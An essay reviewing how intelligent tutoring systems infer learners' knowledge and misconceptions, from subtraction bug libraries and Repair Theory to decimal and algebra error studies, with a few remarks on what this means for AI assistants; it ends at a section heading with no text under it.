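# Inferring what a user knows: lessons from tutoring systems for AI assistants

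## What a student model is and how it is inferred

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that teaches a subject and adapts to the individual learner. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, mostly for mathematics, science and programming. To adapt, the program needs a student model, which is an estimate of what the learner knows and gets wrong. The program can't observe knowledge directly, so it has to infer it from behaviour such as answers to questions, steps in a calculation or moves in a game. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, reviewed the twenty or so systems that then existed and called this inference "diagnosis" because it resembles a doctor inferring a disease from its symptoms.

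*A Review of Student Models Used in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Pavlik, Brawner and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual design, in which the student model is one of four parts. The others are a domain model that holds the subject matter, a tutoring model that picks the next teaching move, and an interface that handles the exchange with the learner. The tutoring model takes the student model as its input, so a wrong estimate of the learner can lead to a wrong teaching decision.

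Suppose a learner is asked which number is larger, 3.4 or 3.671, and answers 3.4. The learner may understand decimals but have clicked the wrong button. Or the learner may not yet have been taught what the digits after the point stand for, and guessed. Or the learner may reason that thousandths are smaller than tenths, so a number with thousandths must be smaller. *Misconceptions Reconceived* (Smith, diSessa and Roschelle, 1994) traces this kind of reasoning to what children have already learned about common fractions.

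A teacher who knew the cause of each error would respond differently to each learner. The learner who misclicked only needs the error pointed out, while the untaught learner needs a lesson on place value. The learner with the fraction rule needs to see where the rule breaks, for instance on 3.4 and 3.400, which are equal even though 3.400 is written to the thousandths place. Repeating the standard lesson may leave the rule in place. Smith and colleagues cite many studies in which wrong ideas survived instruction, sometimes alongside the correct idea.

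Jin, Dass and Goel (2026), in *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, built these differences into Ivy, an AI coach for a graduate course at Georgia Tech. For every wrong option on nine quiz questions, they recorded the type of error, the belief behind it and the feedback that fits. For a slip, Ivy hints at the specific fix and leaves the learner's plan alone. For a conceptual gap, it explains the missing concept and checks that the learner has understood it. When the learner has misunderstood how a cause leads to its effect, it clarifies the link. Raters scored feedback from 0 to 2, with and without these records. With the records, accuracy rose only from 1.42 to 1.58, a difference that chance could explain, but the score for addressing the learner's particular error rose from 0.95 to 1.50, and the score for offering a clear next step rose from 0.47 to 1.32. An explanation can evidently be correct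 without addressing the learner's error. But Jin and colleagues did not measure whether anyone learned more. Their records also assign a single cause to each wrong option, so they don't distinguish a learner who clicked it by accident from one who believed it.

*AdaTutor* (2026) compares kinds of feedback more directly, using simulated learners. It covers 40 pairings of a school mathematics problem with a learner profile, half with a knowledge gap and half with a misconception. The simulated learner's knowledge changed when the feedback addressed its own difficulty, but not when it was asked to try again or given feedback on a different skill. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was meant to check that the simulation behaves as its designers think real learners do.

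### Slips, guesses and misconceptions

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes tutors for algebra and programming that treat each rule as either learned or unlearned. The tutors allow some chance of a slip, which is a wrong answer from a student who has learned the rule, and some chance of a guess, which is a right answer from a student who hasn't. Knowledge tracing starts from those two states and updates its estimate of whether the student has learned the rule after every answer.

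A guess in this sense need not involve luck. A learner who ignores the decimal point and compares 34 with 3,671 will every time correctly answer that 3.671 is larger. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) points out that most recent work on detecting misconceptions starts from a wrong answer and tries to identify the misconception that produced it. That approach never examines this learner, whose answer is correct.

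Smith and colleagues define a misconception as a conception "that produces a systematic pattern of errors", so one wrong answer is not enough to establish one. They also criticise authors who use the word for the error pattern alone, without specifying the idea that generates it. Their main objection is to the view that teaching must replace misconceptions with expert concepts. The learner who ignores the decimal point is applying a method that works for whole numbers, and they argue that learning consists largely of refining and reorganising such knowledge. If they are right, a student model that marks each idea as present or absent considerably simplifies what the student knows, even when every mark is accurate.

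The line between a missing skill and a misconception is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, sort wrong answers into five classes, and their misconception class includes an "absent concept" as well as a faulty one. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write wrong answers in a given class, 18 of 100 drafts did not fit that class. Yang and Li add that collections of learners' errors rarely record why the learner went wrong. Without that record, a diagnosis usually can't be checked against the actual cause of the error.

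### Working backwards from an answer

VanLehn describes diagnosis as "the inverse of interpretation". Interpretation here means problem solving: it takes a body of knowledge and a problem and produces a solution. Diagnosis takes the problem and the solution and has to recover the knowledge. In symbols, a solver computes S = f(K, P), where K is the knowledge, P the problem and S the solution. A diagnostician has P and S and looks for a K that fits. The trouble is that several values of K may fit equally well. The decimals show it on a small scale:

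| How the learner compares | 3.4 or 3.671? | 3.4 or 3.12? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of place value | 3.671 | 3.4 |
| Whole-number rule: ignore the point | 3.671 | 3.12 |
| Fraction rule: more decimal places means smaller | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A tutor that asks only about 3.671 cannot tell sound understanding from the whole-number rule, and asking only about 3.12 leaves the same problem with the fraction rule. Asking both questions separates all three learners, since each row gives a different pair of answers. Statisticians call this identifiability, meaning that only one explanation fits the data.

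The two questions separate the three rules only if the learner never slips or guesses. A learner who picks at random will match any given row one time in four, so two questions are too few for a reliable result. The fourth possible pair of answers, 3.4 and then 3.12, matches no row. A program built with only these three rules would have to attribute that pair to a slip or a guess, though the learner might hold a fourth idea that the program's designers never thought of.

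### What makes diagnosis easy or hard

VanLehn classifies student models by how much of the learner's work reaches the program, what type of knowledge the subject involves, and how the learner may differ from an expert.

The amount of evidence, which VanLehn calls bandwidth, is perhaps the most important of these. At the low end, the program receives only the final answer. With more bandwidth, it also receives the intermediate steps, such as each line of an algebra solution, and at the high end it receives something close to the learner's thoughts, usually because it asks for them. Among programming tutors, PROUST worked from the first complete program that a learner submitted. Spade, which its designer never finished, would have followed every edit. Anderson's Lisp Tutor gave learners menus of goals and strategies, and their choices revealed part of their planning.

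The inference from what a learner did to what the learner knows is much shorter when the program has evidence about each step. In model tracing, the program lists the rules that an informed person might apply next, compares the results with what the learner did, and credits the learner with whichever rule matches. VanLehn notes that this can still go wrong, because a learner who guesses the next step gets credit for knowing the rule. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe follow every step but generally do not try to diagnose misconceptions. They reject a step they do not recognise and leave the learner to think again.

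The type of knowledge affects how hard it is to infer what a student knows, because a more complicated way of reaching an answer is harder to reconstruct. The easiest type is a procedure in which the state of the problem alone determines the next action, since the program can observe both. Procedures with subgoals are harder because the program can't observe the subgoals. For example, a student doing a long subtraction may be halfway through borrowing across a zero, but the written work doesn't show that intention. Declarative knowledge, meaning facts that a person searches and combines, as in geography or meteorology, is the hardest because a wrong answer may come from any of the many facts the student could have used. VanLehn concedes that the boundary between procedures and facts is blurred.

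The remaining dimension is how a learner can differ from an expert. The simplest choice is an overlay model, which represents the learner as knowing part of what the expert knows and nothing that conflicts with it. *Overlays*, a paper on the technique and its use in the game coach WUSOR-II, describes such a model as a set of hypotheses about the learner's familiarity with each of the expert's skills. Pavlik and colleagues trace the groundwork to a 1962 monograph by Smallwood, who proposed dividing a subject into concepts and estimating how a learner with a given history would answer a given question. Overlays were the most common student models when VanLehn wrote. They cannot represent misconceptions, so the learner with the fraction rule and the learner who has never met decimals are both recorded as missing the same knowledge.

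A program with a bug library can tell them apart. A bug is a misconception written out as a faulty procedure, precise enough to predict the wrong answers it will cause. The program searches a list of known bugs for those that, when added to the expert's knowledge, reproduce what the learner did. Compiling the list takes the most work. The 104 bugs in the subtraction program DEBUGGY came from analyzing several thousand tests by hand. The list should also be nearly complete, because when a learner has a bug that isn't on it, the program will try to fit the answers with a combination of other bugs and may misdiagnose the learner completely.

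The other way to represent wrong ideas is to assemble bugs from parts during the diagnosis. A program called ACM built them from a set of actions and the conditions under which a learner might take them. With A actions and P conditions, it could express roughly A × 2^P bugs, or 5,120 for five actions and ten conditions.

That flexibility requires more data. If a tutor records only whether each answer was right or wrong, each mark can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so identifying one bug from a library of 100 takes at least 7 answers, and identifying one from 5,120 takes at least 13. If the learner may hold any two of those 5,120 at once, there are about 13 million pairs and the minimum rises to 24. The wrong answer itself usually reveals more than the mark, which lowers these figures, while slips and guesses raise them. VanLehn uses information theory to argue that, in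 general, a model that can express more hypotheses needs more evidence to choose among them. A tutor can ask fewer questions by picking each one so that the remaining candidates predict different answers, as with the 3.12 question above.

More detail in a student model is not always useful. If the tutor can only reteach the whole procedure, an exact description of the learner's bug doesn't help. VanLehn observed that nobody had checked whether finer diagnosis produced better teaching, though most designers in 1987 assumed it would. Pavlik and colleagues ask designers to look for the most useful student model, which may not be the most correct one, and to consider the cost of building it.

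### What the estimate is for

VanLehn lists four common uses of a student model. The tutor can use it to decide when a learner has mastered a topic and should move on. The tutor can also offer unsolicited advice, and stay silent when the learner is doing well or the situation is too complicated for advice to help. It can choose problems a little beyond the learner's present ability. And it can phrase explanations using concepts the learner already has.

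The harm a mistaken estimate does depends on how the estimate is used. When a tutor is deciding whether a learner should advance, overestimating the learner leaves a gap that affects every later topic that builds on the missing skill, while underestimating the learner leads to some unnecessary practice. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a tutor that looks for misconceptions behind right answers. A false alarm leads to a follow-up question, which does little harm because explaining one's reasoning is good practice, whereas a miss leaves the misconception unchallenged. False alarms are more of a problem when flags go to a teacher, because they use up the teacher's time.

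AI assistants make the same kind of inference about their users. An assistant's user model is its estimate, explicit or internal, of what the user knows. How much to explain, which terms to leave undefined and whether to correct a premise all depend on that knowledge. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, allowed contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history to override some default behaviours without explicit instruction from the user (OpenAI, 2025).

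An AI assistant infers what a user knows under conditions that are mostly worse than a tutoring system's. Its evidence is usually free text on a subject the user chose, with no test or answer key. In VanLehn's hardest case, the program must infer declarative knowledge from final answers alone and assemble misconceptions from parts. An assistant often works close to this case, because no one has a library of all the misconceptions people have about tax, medicine and plumbing. Its one advantage is that users sometimes write out their reasoning, which reveals more of their thinking than a multiple-choice answer would.

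It makes sense to ask the same questions about a subtraction program, a chatbot or a scheme that relies on people to check an AI's work. What did someone infer about a person's knowledge, and from how much evidence? How did the inference fail, and whom did the failure harm?

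## Subtraction errors: finding a faulty procedure and testing whether it lasts

Some learners' wrong answers in written subtraction are regular enough to predict digit by digit. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a learner who answers 306 − 138 with 78 instead of 168. A teacher might say that this learner has trouble borrowing across a zero, which predicts an error on 305 − 117 but not on 315 − 117. VanLehn identifies a bug that also predicts the wrong answers themselves. To borrow across a zero correctly, a learner takes one from the hundreds, changes the zero in the tens column to a nine and adds ten to the units. This learner leaves the zero unchanged, and should therefore answer 305 − 117 with 98. The same learner has a second bug, which is to write the repeated digit instead of zero when both digits in a column are equal, so that 34 − 14 becomes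 24.

Working out two bugs by hand from a page of answers is slow. From the late 1970s, John Seely Brown, Richard Burton and VanLehn used computer programs to do it for thousands of learners.

### How BUGGY and DEBUGGY find bugs

BUGGY, the first of these programs, had a library of 55 bugs. It also treated every pair of bugs as a possible diagnosis, so that it could recognise learners with two bugs at once. VanLehn puts the number of pairs at about 3,025, which is 55 × 55 and counts each pair in both orders. Before any learner took the test, BUGGY calculated the answer that each diagnosis would produce for every problem and arranged the results in a decision tree. The first problem is at the root, with a branch for each answer that some diagnosis produces. Each branch leads to the second problem, which splits the remaining diagnoses further, and so on to the last problem. BUGGY diagnoses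 a learner by following their answers along the branches. On a well-designed test, only one diagnosis remains at the end of each path, although VanLehn notes that short tests with this property are very hard to write.

One slip, such as writing 3 for 9 − 5, is enough to make this process take the wrong branch. BUGGY therefore searches the tree for a diagnosis that explains the answers with as few slips as possible. This rule is reasonable, but a learner who slipped three times may get a false diagnosis that needs only one slip. Giving the learner more problems reduces that risk. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted that a bug existed only if it generated the answers to an entire test. *McMining* (2025) makes the same point about programming, where a suspected misconception about a function becomes more likely each time the student writes another faulty program that uses the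 function.

BUGGY's method becomes impractical when learners have more than two bugs. Burton found some with four, and covering every set of four would have meant about 9 million combinations and a tree with trillions of nodes. His next program, DEBUGGY, had a larger library of 104 bugs but combined them only after seeing a learner's answers. It starts with perhaps ten bugs that each explain some of the answers, and forms all the pairs. It then adds pairs that include bugs from a stored list of bugs that others tend to hide. From these 200 or so candidates it keeps the ones that match the answers best, combines them again, and stops when the match no longer improves. DEBUGGY can find four or five bugs in one learner this way. Because it accepts the best match even if it is imperfect, an occasional slip need not rule out the right diagnosis.

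### Choosing a problem that separates the diagnoses

Bugs can change one another's effects, so DEBUGGY has to work out what each combination would produce. VanLehn gives an example with two bugs. One, "0 − N = 0", leads a learner to write zero in any column where the top digit is zero. The other, "smaller from larger", leads a learner to subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger one and never borrow.

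| Learner | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
| No bug | 22 | 656 |
| 0 − N = 0 | 30 | 706 |
| Smaller from larger | 38 | 744 |
| Both bugs | 30 | 744 |

On 712 − 56, the learner with only the zero bug borrows for the units column, which reduces the 1 in the tens column to 0. The tens column becomes 0 − 5, so the learner writes 0 there and gets 706. The learner with both bugs doesn't borrow, so the 1 stays in the tens column and the zero bug never applies. The answer is 744, the same as for a learner who has only "smaller from larger".

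An answer of 30 to the first problem therefore fits two diagnoses, as does an answer of 744 to the second. If the learner makes no slips, an answer of 38 to the first problem or 706 to the second is enough for a diagnosis. But identifying a learner with both bugs requires both answers, 30 to the first problem and 744 to the second.

BUGGY and DEBUGGY work from a fixed set of problems. Burton's interactive version, IDEBUGGY, chooses the next problem after seeing the answers so far. It tries to construct a problem for which each remaining diagnosis predicts a different answer. For example, 730 − 158 would distinguish the four learners in the table. The correct answer is 572, while the zero bug gives 580, "smaller from larger" gives 628, and both together give 620. IDEBUGGY can't always find such a problem, so it searches for a fixed amount of time and then uses the best one it has found. VanLehn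 reports that learners sometimes had to wait too long for the next problem, but that this method can give very accurate diagnoses from far fewer problems than a fixed test needs. It still needs some repetition, because answers such as 620 and 628 differ in only one digit, and a single slip could turn one into the other.

### When the right bug is not in the library

An incomplete library can mislead all three programs. Suppose the library lacks "0 − N = 0" but includes a bug that Brown and VanLehn call Zero-Instead-of-Borrow, in which the learner writes zero in every column where the top digit is too small. Both bugs give 30 on 50 − 28. On 712 − 56, Zero-Instead-of-Borrow gives 700, one digit away from the learner's answer of 706. A program could accept the wrong bug and count the 6 as a slip. The teacher would then reteach borrowing from the beginning to a learner who borrows correctly unless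 the top digit is zero.

Something like this seems to have happened with real learners. VanLehn reports that when researchers added new bugs predicted by Repair Theory to DEBUGGY's library and reanalysed old tests, the new bugs fitted some learners' answers much better.

### Repair Theory and bug migration

Repair Theory is Brown and VanLehn's explanation of why learners develop these bugs and not others. In the theory, a learner starts with an incomplete procedure, often because the relevant lesson is still to come. American schools spread subtraction over about ten lessons and three years, so a test can easily include problems that a learner has not yet been taught to solve. On such a problem, the learner may reach a step that seems impossible. A computer program would usually stop there, but a learner taking a test tends to improvise a way past it. Brown and VanLehn call the step an impasse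 and the improvisation a repair.

One gap in a learner's knowledge, such as never having learned to borrow, can lead to four different bugs. In 50 − 28, this learner can't do the first column, 0 − 8. One repair is to skip the column and leave a blank, and another is to give up on the problem. The learner might also swap the digits and write 8, which produces the answer 38 and the bug "smaller from larger". Or the learner might reason that someone who has no apples and has to give away eight still has none, and write 0. This produces the answer 30 and the bug Zero-Instead-of-Borrow.

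Brown and VanLehn assume that the choice of repair doesn't depend on how the gap arose, which limits their freedom to adjust the theory. If they add a repair to account for one bug, they must also accept the bugs it would produce at every other impasse. Some of these look absurd, so the theory includes "critics", rules that learners pick up from worked examples and use to reject certain repairs. One critic forbids a blank in the middle of an answer. It blocks a bug that experts consider impossible, but it also blocks one that real learners have.

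The theory generated 33 procedures when applied to a standard version of subtraction. Sixteen of them were known bugs in September 1979, and researchers had found five more by December. That is a good sign for the theory, since it predicted bugs that nobody had yet seen. But those 21 were less than a quarter of the 89 bugs known at the time. Brown and VanLehn found that nine extra conditions for triggering repairs would raise the number to 43, but they left these out because they had chosen them to fit the data.

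The theory also predicts that bugs will change. A repair gets learners through the current problem but doesn't fill the gap in their knowledge, so they may repair the same impasse differently a few days later. Brown and VanLehn called this replacement of one bug by another "bug migration", and expected it to occur between bugs that are different repairs of the same impasse. A learner who remembers a repair would keep the same bug for months, while one who keeps changing repairs would show several related bugs in a single test. DEBUGGY gives no diagnosis for the second learner, because no single bug fits the whole test.

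VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reproduces a test by one learner who changed repairs partway through. The textbooks in his study introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost. In a three-column problem like 365 − 109, these are different columns, so the learner has to decide which one to borrow from. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, borrowing from the next column gives the correct 256, and adding ten to the units without borrowing gives 266. The learner added ten without borrowing on three early problems, borrowed from the correct column on the next two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. A tutor given only the early problems would have recorded a different bug from one given only the later ones.

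VanLehn overstates the case when he presents bug migration as a striking success for the theory, predicted before there was any evidence. Brown and VanLehn already mention anecdotal evidence of migration in *Repair Theory*, and they recall reacting with "shock and disbelief" to data that suggested it. They also say that a failed prediction would not have refuted the theory, because the prediction needs an extra assumption about how learners remember repairs. VanLehn's later study, *Bugs Are Not Enough* (1982), is more useful evidence. According to his *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (1985), the study confirmed that bugs can appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between.

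### How long subtraction bugs last

The 1982 study also found learners whose bugs did not change. According to VanLehn's later summary, learners who showed one bug throughout a test often showed it again two days later, and some had the same bug on tests six months apart. The summary gives no rates, so it is evidence that lasting bugs exist but not of how common they are. By 1990, VanLehn was describing instability as a general feature of learners' bugs. "Students shift back and forth among bugs", he wrote in his book *Mind Bugs*, as quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, an online summary of the theory.

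VanLehn gives rates by school grade from one of the studies. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Grade | No bugs | Stable bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Fourth | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Fifth | 60% | 13% | 27% |

These figures compare different learners in each grade, and the researchers tested most learners only once, so "stable" probably means consistent within a single test. VanLehn attributes the fall in stable bugs to more of the older learners knowing the correct procedure, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share with a stable bug also fell among learners who were not free of bugs, from about 60% in third grade to about a third in fifth grade. In every grade, roughly three in ten learners were not free of bugs but were too inconsistent to count as having a stable one.

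*Observations about the Application of Artificial Intelligence Research to Education* calls AI researchers' deterministic view of learners' behaviour "romantic and too optimistic", but counts the attention to bugs among AI's most important contributions. Both judgements seem fair. A list of right and wrong marks would not have revealed the stable bugs that half of the third-graders had, but a program that assumes every learner follows a fixed procedure will be wrong about many of the others.

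VanLehn suggests that some bugs last because learners sometimes treat their own improvised repairs as examples to learn from. A learner who gets past an impasse by borrowing from the leftmost column, for instance, may come to think of this as the rule. Learners who pay no attention to a repair learn nothing from it and may do something else next time. VanLehn calls this account mostly speculation, and he had not yet built a working model of it. If he is right, though, a test on untaught material could give some learners a lasting bug.

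### Decimal misconceptions over a week and over several years

Studies of decimals provide the rates that the subtraction retests lack. Goguadze, Sosnovsky and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Bayesian Student Model for Detecting Decimal Misconceptions*, studied 255 learners at a middle school in Pittsburgh. Many wrong options in their problems point to particular misconceptions. For example, choosing 0.37 as larger than 0.5 suggests that the learner thinks longer decimals are larger. After adjusting their model on 70% of the learners, they used the other learners' answers on two tests to predict their answers on a third test a week later. They predicted the exact answer 60% of the time, and whether it would be right or wrong 69% of the time. Both rates were well above random guessing, but that is a weak comparison when some answers are much more common than others. The learners had also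 studied decimals between the first two tests, so the 60% doesn't measure how long a misconception lasts without instruction.

The longest study is from Melbourne. Steinle and Stacey (2003), in *Grade-related trends in the prevalence and persistence of decimal misconceptions*, followed 3,204 learners in Grades 4 to 10, who completed 9,862 tests over about three years. The 12 schools received no instructions to teach decimals differently. Steinle and Stacey's *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation* gives the average gap between a learner's tests as 8.3 months. In each test, learners had to circle the larger number in each of 30 pairs of decimals. The researchers then gave the test one of 12 codes based on the pattern of answers. Each code stands for one or two ways of thinking.

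Most learners were very consistent within a single test. The test included five pairs like 4.8 and 4.63, which a learner who thinks longer decimals are larger should get wrong, and five like 5.736 and 5.62, which that learner should get right. A learner who thinks shorter decimals are larger should do the opposite. In 72% of the 3,531 tests from 1997, the learner got all ten pairs right, or got one group all right and the other all wrong. Those results are three of the 36 possible combinations of scores on the two groups.

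The same learners were much less consistent from one test to the next. In secondary school, the most persistent code was for learners who choose 0.3 as larger than 0.4, perhaps because 1/3 is larger than 1/4 or −3 is larger than −4. Of the Grade 8 learners with this code who took another test, 40% received it again. Steinle and Stacey conclude that learners "tend to answer consistently from one test to another", but even for this code, most learners received a different one on the next test. After more than two years, about one in six learners with this code, or with the code for treating the digits after the point as a whole number, still answered in the same way.

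These rates could overstate or understate how long a wrong idea lasts. A few slips can change a test's code even though the learner's thinking hasn't changed, which makes ideas look less persistent than they are. A learner who switches from the fraction analogy to the negative-number analogy keeps the same code, so the change is missed. Steinle and Stacey (2004), in *Persistence of Decimal Misconceptions and Readiness to Move to Expertise*, found that progress also depended on the particular misconception and the learner's grade, so a single persistence rate for all misconceptions would be misleading. Learners whose answers fitted no code were more likely to become experts by their next test than learners with a clear misconception, which means that failing to reach a diagnosis is sometimes encouraging.

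Even among learners who had tested as expert, one in five failed to do so on some later test. Steinle and Stacey think that many of these learners had memorised a procedure that works for most decimals. The procedure gives no answer for a pair like 0.45 and 0.453, because a learner comparing digit by digit runs out of digits in the shorter number. The learner may then guess or go back to an old misconception. Steinle and Stacey think much teaching hides misconceptions without removing them.

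The decimal test had the same weakness as an incomplete bug library. In a related study of more than 500 trainee teachers, 13% chose 0 as larger than 0.6. Many of them made errors only on comparisons with zero, so the main test, which had no such comparison, would have classified them as experts. Steinle and Stacey point out that researchers need the right questions to discover how learners think, but can't write those questions without already knowing how learners think. IDEBUGGY can't solve this, because it only looks for subtraction problems that distinguish between the diagnoses already on its list.

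### How long to trust a diagnosis

Many learners have a stable misconception over the length of one test, and some keep it for days or even months, but a tutor can't tell which ones from a single test. This was a problem for DEBUGGY because teachers could send their learners' answers by post and receive the diagnoses a few days later. By then, a learner might have moved on to another bug, and the teacher would prepare a lesson on an error the learner no longer made. A tutor that acts on a diagnosis in the same session avoids most of this risk. After a gap of several months, even the most persistent decimal misconception in secondary school was gone by the next test more often than not, so a tutor with an old diagnosis has good reason to test the learner again before relying on it.

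If Repair Theory is right, a learner who can't borrow across a zero can go through several bugs while still missing the same step. A lesson on that step would help with whichever bug the learner has at the time, so a tutor might do better to record the missing step as the lasting part of its student model and treat the exact bug as a description of that day's work. Researchers used algebra to test the separate question of whether knowing the exact bug makes teaching more effective.

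## Algebra errors: false diagnoses and whether diagnosis helps teaching

A learner solving 2x + 4 = 9 should subtract 4 from both sides to get 2x = 5, so x = 5/2. Some learners instead move the 4 to the other side without changing its sign, which gives 2x = 13 and x = 13/2. Derek Sleeman, a computer scientist who began studying such errors at the University of Leeds, used the term mal-rule for a faulty rule like this, which is the algebraic equivalent of a bug in subtraction.

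*Mis-generalization* (Sleeman, 1984) sorts algebra errors into four classes. A manipulative mal-rule is a correct rule with one stage missing or replaced by a wrong one, as when a learner moves a number across the equals sign without changing its sign. A parsing error comes from misreading the notation, such as taking 3x to mean 3 + x. Clerical errors include miscopying a number, and "random" errors follow no pattern that Sleeman could find. The class matters to a teacher because a learner who thinks 3x means 3 + x will make little sense of advice to divide both sides by 3.

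### How one wrong answer gets several diagnoses

Sleeman's first program for diagnosing these errors was the Leeds Modelling System (LMS). Its successor, PIXIE, also taught learners how to correct them. Like BUGGY, both programs compared a learner's answers with the answers that combinations of correct and faulty rules would produce.

*Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) explains how PIXIE generates these combinations before a lesson. It starts with the rules that correctly solve one type of equation and swaps in the known faulty versions. If a solution needs three rules, and two of them have one faulty version each, there are four combinations. If two of the rules can also change places, there are eight. Six rules with three faulty versions each would give 4,096 combinations, even without changing the order.

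PIXIE has to consider order because a learner can go wrong by applying correct rules in the wrong order. On 2x = 3 × 4 + 5, a learner who adds before multiplying gets 2x = 27 instead of 2x = 17. PIXIE drops duplicate combinations, computes the answer each remaining one gives to each equation, and stores the results. This makes it fast during a lesson, but it can recognise only the mal-rules already in its library. Its designers looked through the unexplained answers afterwards and added new mal-rules by hand when the errors were consistent.

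Adding mal-rules has a cost, because a larger library contains more explanations for the same answer. Moore and Sleeman show three ways to get x = 19 from 3x + 4 = 19:

| Subtract 4 from one side only | Read 3x as x + 3 | Add 3x and 4 to make 7x |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 4 − 4 = 19 | x + 7 = 19 | 7x = 19 |
| 3x = 19 | x + 7 − 7 = 19 | 7x/7 = 19 |
| 3x/3 = 19 | x = 19 | x = 19 |
| x = 19 | | |

On harder equations, PIXIE had up to 12 routes to a single wrong answer. A second equation can sometimes distinguish between them. For example, two faulty methods both give x = 14 for 3x + 4x = 21. Both start by separating the numbers from the x's to get 2x + 7 = 21. One learner then correctly gets 2x = 14 but divides only the left side by 2. The other moves the 7 without changing its sign, gets 2x = 28 and divides correctly. On 6x + 3x = 36, the first learner would answer 27 and the second 22.5.

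Some pairs of mal-rules give the same answer whatever numbers the equation contains. A learner who reads 3x = 5 as x + 3 = 5 and removes the 3 from the left side only will answer 5. So will a learner who reads 3x correctly but divides only the left side by 3. Both would answer b to any equation of the form ax = b, so a tutor could not tell them apart by setting more of these equations. It would have to see their working or ask what 3x means.

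### Phantom mal-rules

Sleeman tested LMS with 24 learners aged about 14 and published the study in 1984 as *An Attempt to Understand Students' Understanding of Basic Algebra*. LMS gave them equations to solve and received only their final answers. About four months later, the same learners took a comparable test on paper and explained their methods in detailed interviews.

Some of the mal-rules that LMS inferred were what Sleeman called phantoms, which fitted the answers but did not describe anything the learners were doing. One reason was that LMS required an answer to every task, so a learner with no idea how to begin still had to type something. If such a learner answered 3x + 4 = 19 by copying the 19, all three columns of the table above would fit the answer, but none would describe what the learner did.

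The other reason was that the designers had assumed learners would basically know how to solve equations and would make only small slips in carrying out the steps. The mal-rules were therefore small changes to correct steps, and LMS could not describe a learner who was doing something else entirely.

The interviews revealed several learners of this kind. Some did not rearrange the equation but tried different numbers for x until the two sides balanced. This works on 3x + 4 = 19, where x is 5, and LMS would infer rules that the learner never used. It is much less likely to work on 2x + 4 = 9, because 2 is too small and 3 is too large. If the learner gives up and types 3, the answer is wrong but the method was sensible, and a program built to detect only faulty rearrangement has to look for a mal-rule to explain it.

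Another learner gave each x in an equation its own value. On 2x + 3x = 12, for example, someone who thinks this way could let the first x be 3 and the second be 2, since 6 + 6 = 12. The arithmetic is correct, but the learner doesn't know the convention that x stands for the same number wherever it appears in an equation, and correcting their steps for solving equations wouldn't teach it.

Sleeman also found learners who had several methods available at once when they were interviewed, which goes a little further than bug migration. Any single diagnosis would describe only some of their work.

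The four-month gap weakens the evidence against particular diagnoses. A learner may have used a mal-rule in the first session and dropped it by the interview, especially given how often learners in the decimal studies changed between tests. Learners can also misremember their methods or tidy them up when explaining them. But the gap doesn't account for the methods that LMS could not represent. These are the more serious problem, because more answers of the same kind would not have revealed them.

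Sleeman extended the library after the study, and LMS could then diagnose most of these learners' errors. This was a useful repair, but the new mal-rules came from the same errors that they then explained, so the result doesn't show how well LMS would diagnose errors in another class.

### Asking learners whether the diagnosis is right

PIXIE collected more evidence before making a diagnosis. If several routes led to a learner's answer, it checked any intermediate steps the learner had typed. For instance, a learner who wrote 7x = 19 on the way to 19 must have added 3x and 4. If the steps didn't show which route the learner had taken, PIXIE asked the learner to solve the equation again and show more working. If that failed, it displayed up to three possible routes and asked about each in turn.

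Even when only one route fitted, PIXIE showed it to the learner and asked whether they had worked in a similar way. If the learner said yes, PIXIE explained the error. If not, it discarded the diagnosis and taught the correct method.

This check could discard good diagnoses. In trials, one learner solved 7x = 3 × 2 by writing 7x = 6 and then x = 7/6. PIXIE's version added only the line 7x/7 = 7/6, and the learner rejected it. Other learners rejected versions that wrote out a zero after cancelling two numbers. Moore and Sleeman suspected that learners objected to the extra detail or to an unfamiliar style of working, and planned an experiment to find out which. They also admitted that showing several routes gave learners a lot to read.

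A learner's yes is not conclusive either, because someone who copied the 19 without thinking could easily accept a plausible derivation of it. Still, PIXIE's question let the learner reject a false diagnosis before it affected the lesson, which LMS's list of final answers could not do.

### How far mal-rules recur

Sleeman proposed that algebra learners first make unpredictable errors, then apply mal-rules consistently, and finally solve equations correctly. On this view, a consistent mal-rule is a sign of progress, because the learner at least has a method. The proposal also implies that diagnosis is most useful in the middle stage, since a beginner may have no consistent error to diagnose.

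The Leeds study couldn't establish this order. It tested one group of 24 learners on two occasions, with a different kind of test each time, and researchers would have to follow learners for much longer to see all three stages. Some of the consistency may also have come from phantom mal-rules, created by the way the program fitted answers. In the decimal tests, learners without a recognisable misconception were more likely to progress to expert. If the same were true in algebra, many learners would either skip the middle stage or be delayed by it.

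In *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error*, Payne and Squibb (1990) examined the consistency of mal-rules using errors from learners at different schools. Learners often applied a mal-rule on one problem but not on another where it would also have fitted. Many of the mal-rules needed to explain errors at one school were also rare or missing at another, so a library compiled at one school could be badly incomplete for another.

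The errors students make also change over time within a single school. Booth, Barbieri and colleagues analysed algebra students' written work at several points in the school year and found that different types of error became prominent at different times. So the frequency of each error in the autumn may be a poor basis for diagnosis in the spring.

*MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of mal-rules written as computer code, is too confident in calling misconceptions "remarkably stable". The subtraction and decimal retests showed that some are. But predicting a learner's next error requires assuming that the learner's misconceptions are stable, and Payne and Squibb's results are a reason not to assume this of any particular learner.

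### Explaining the error or reteaching the method

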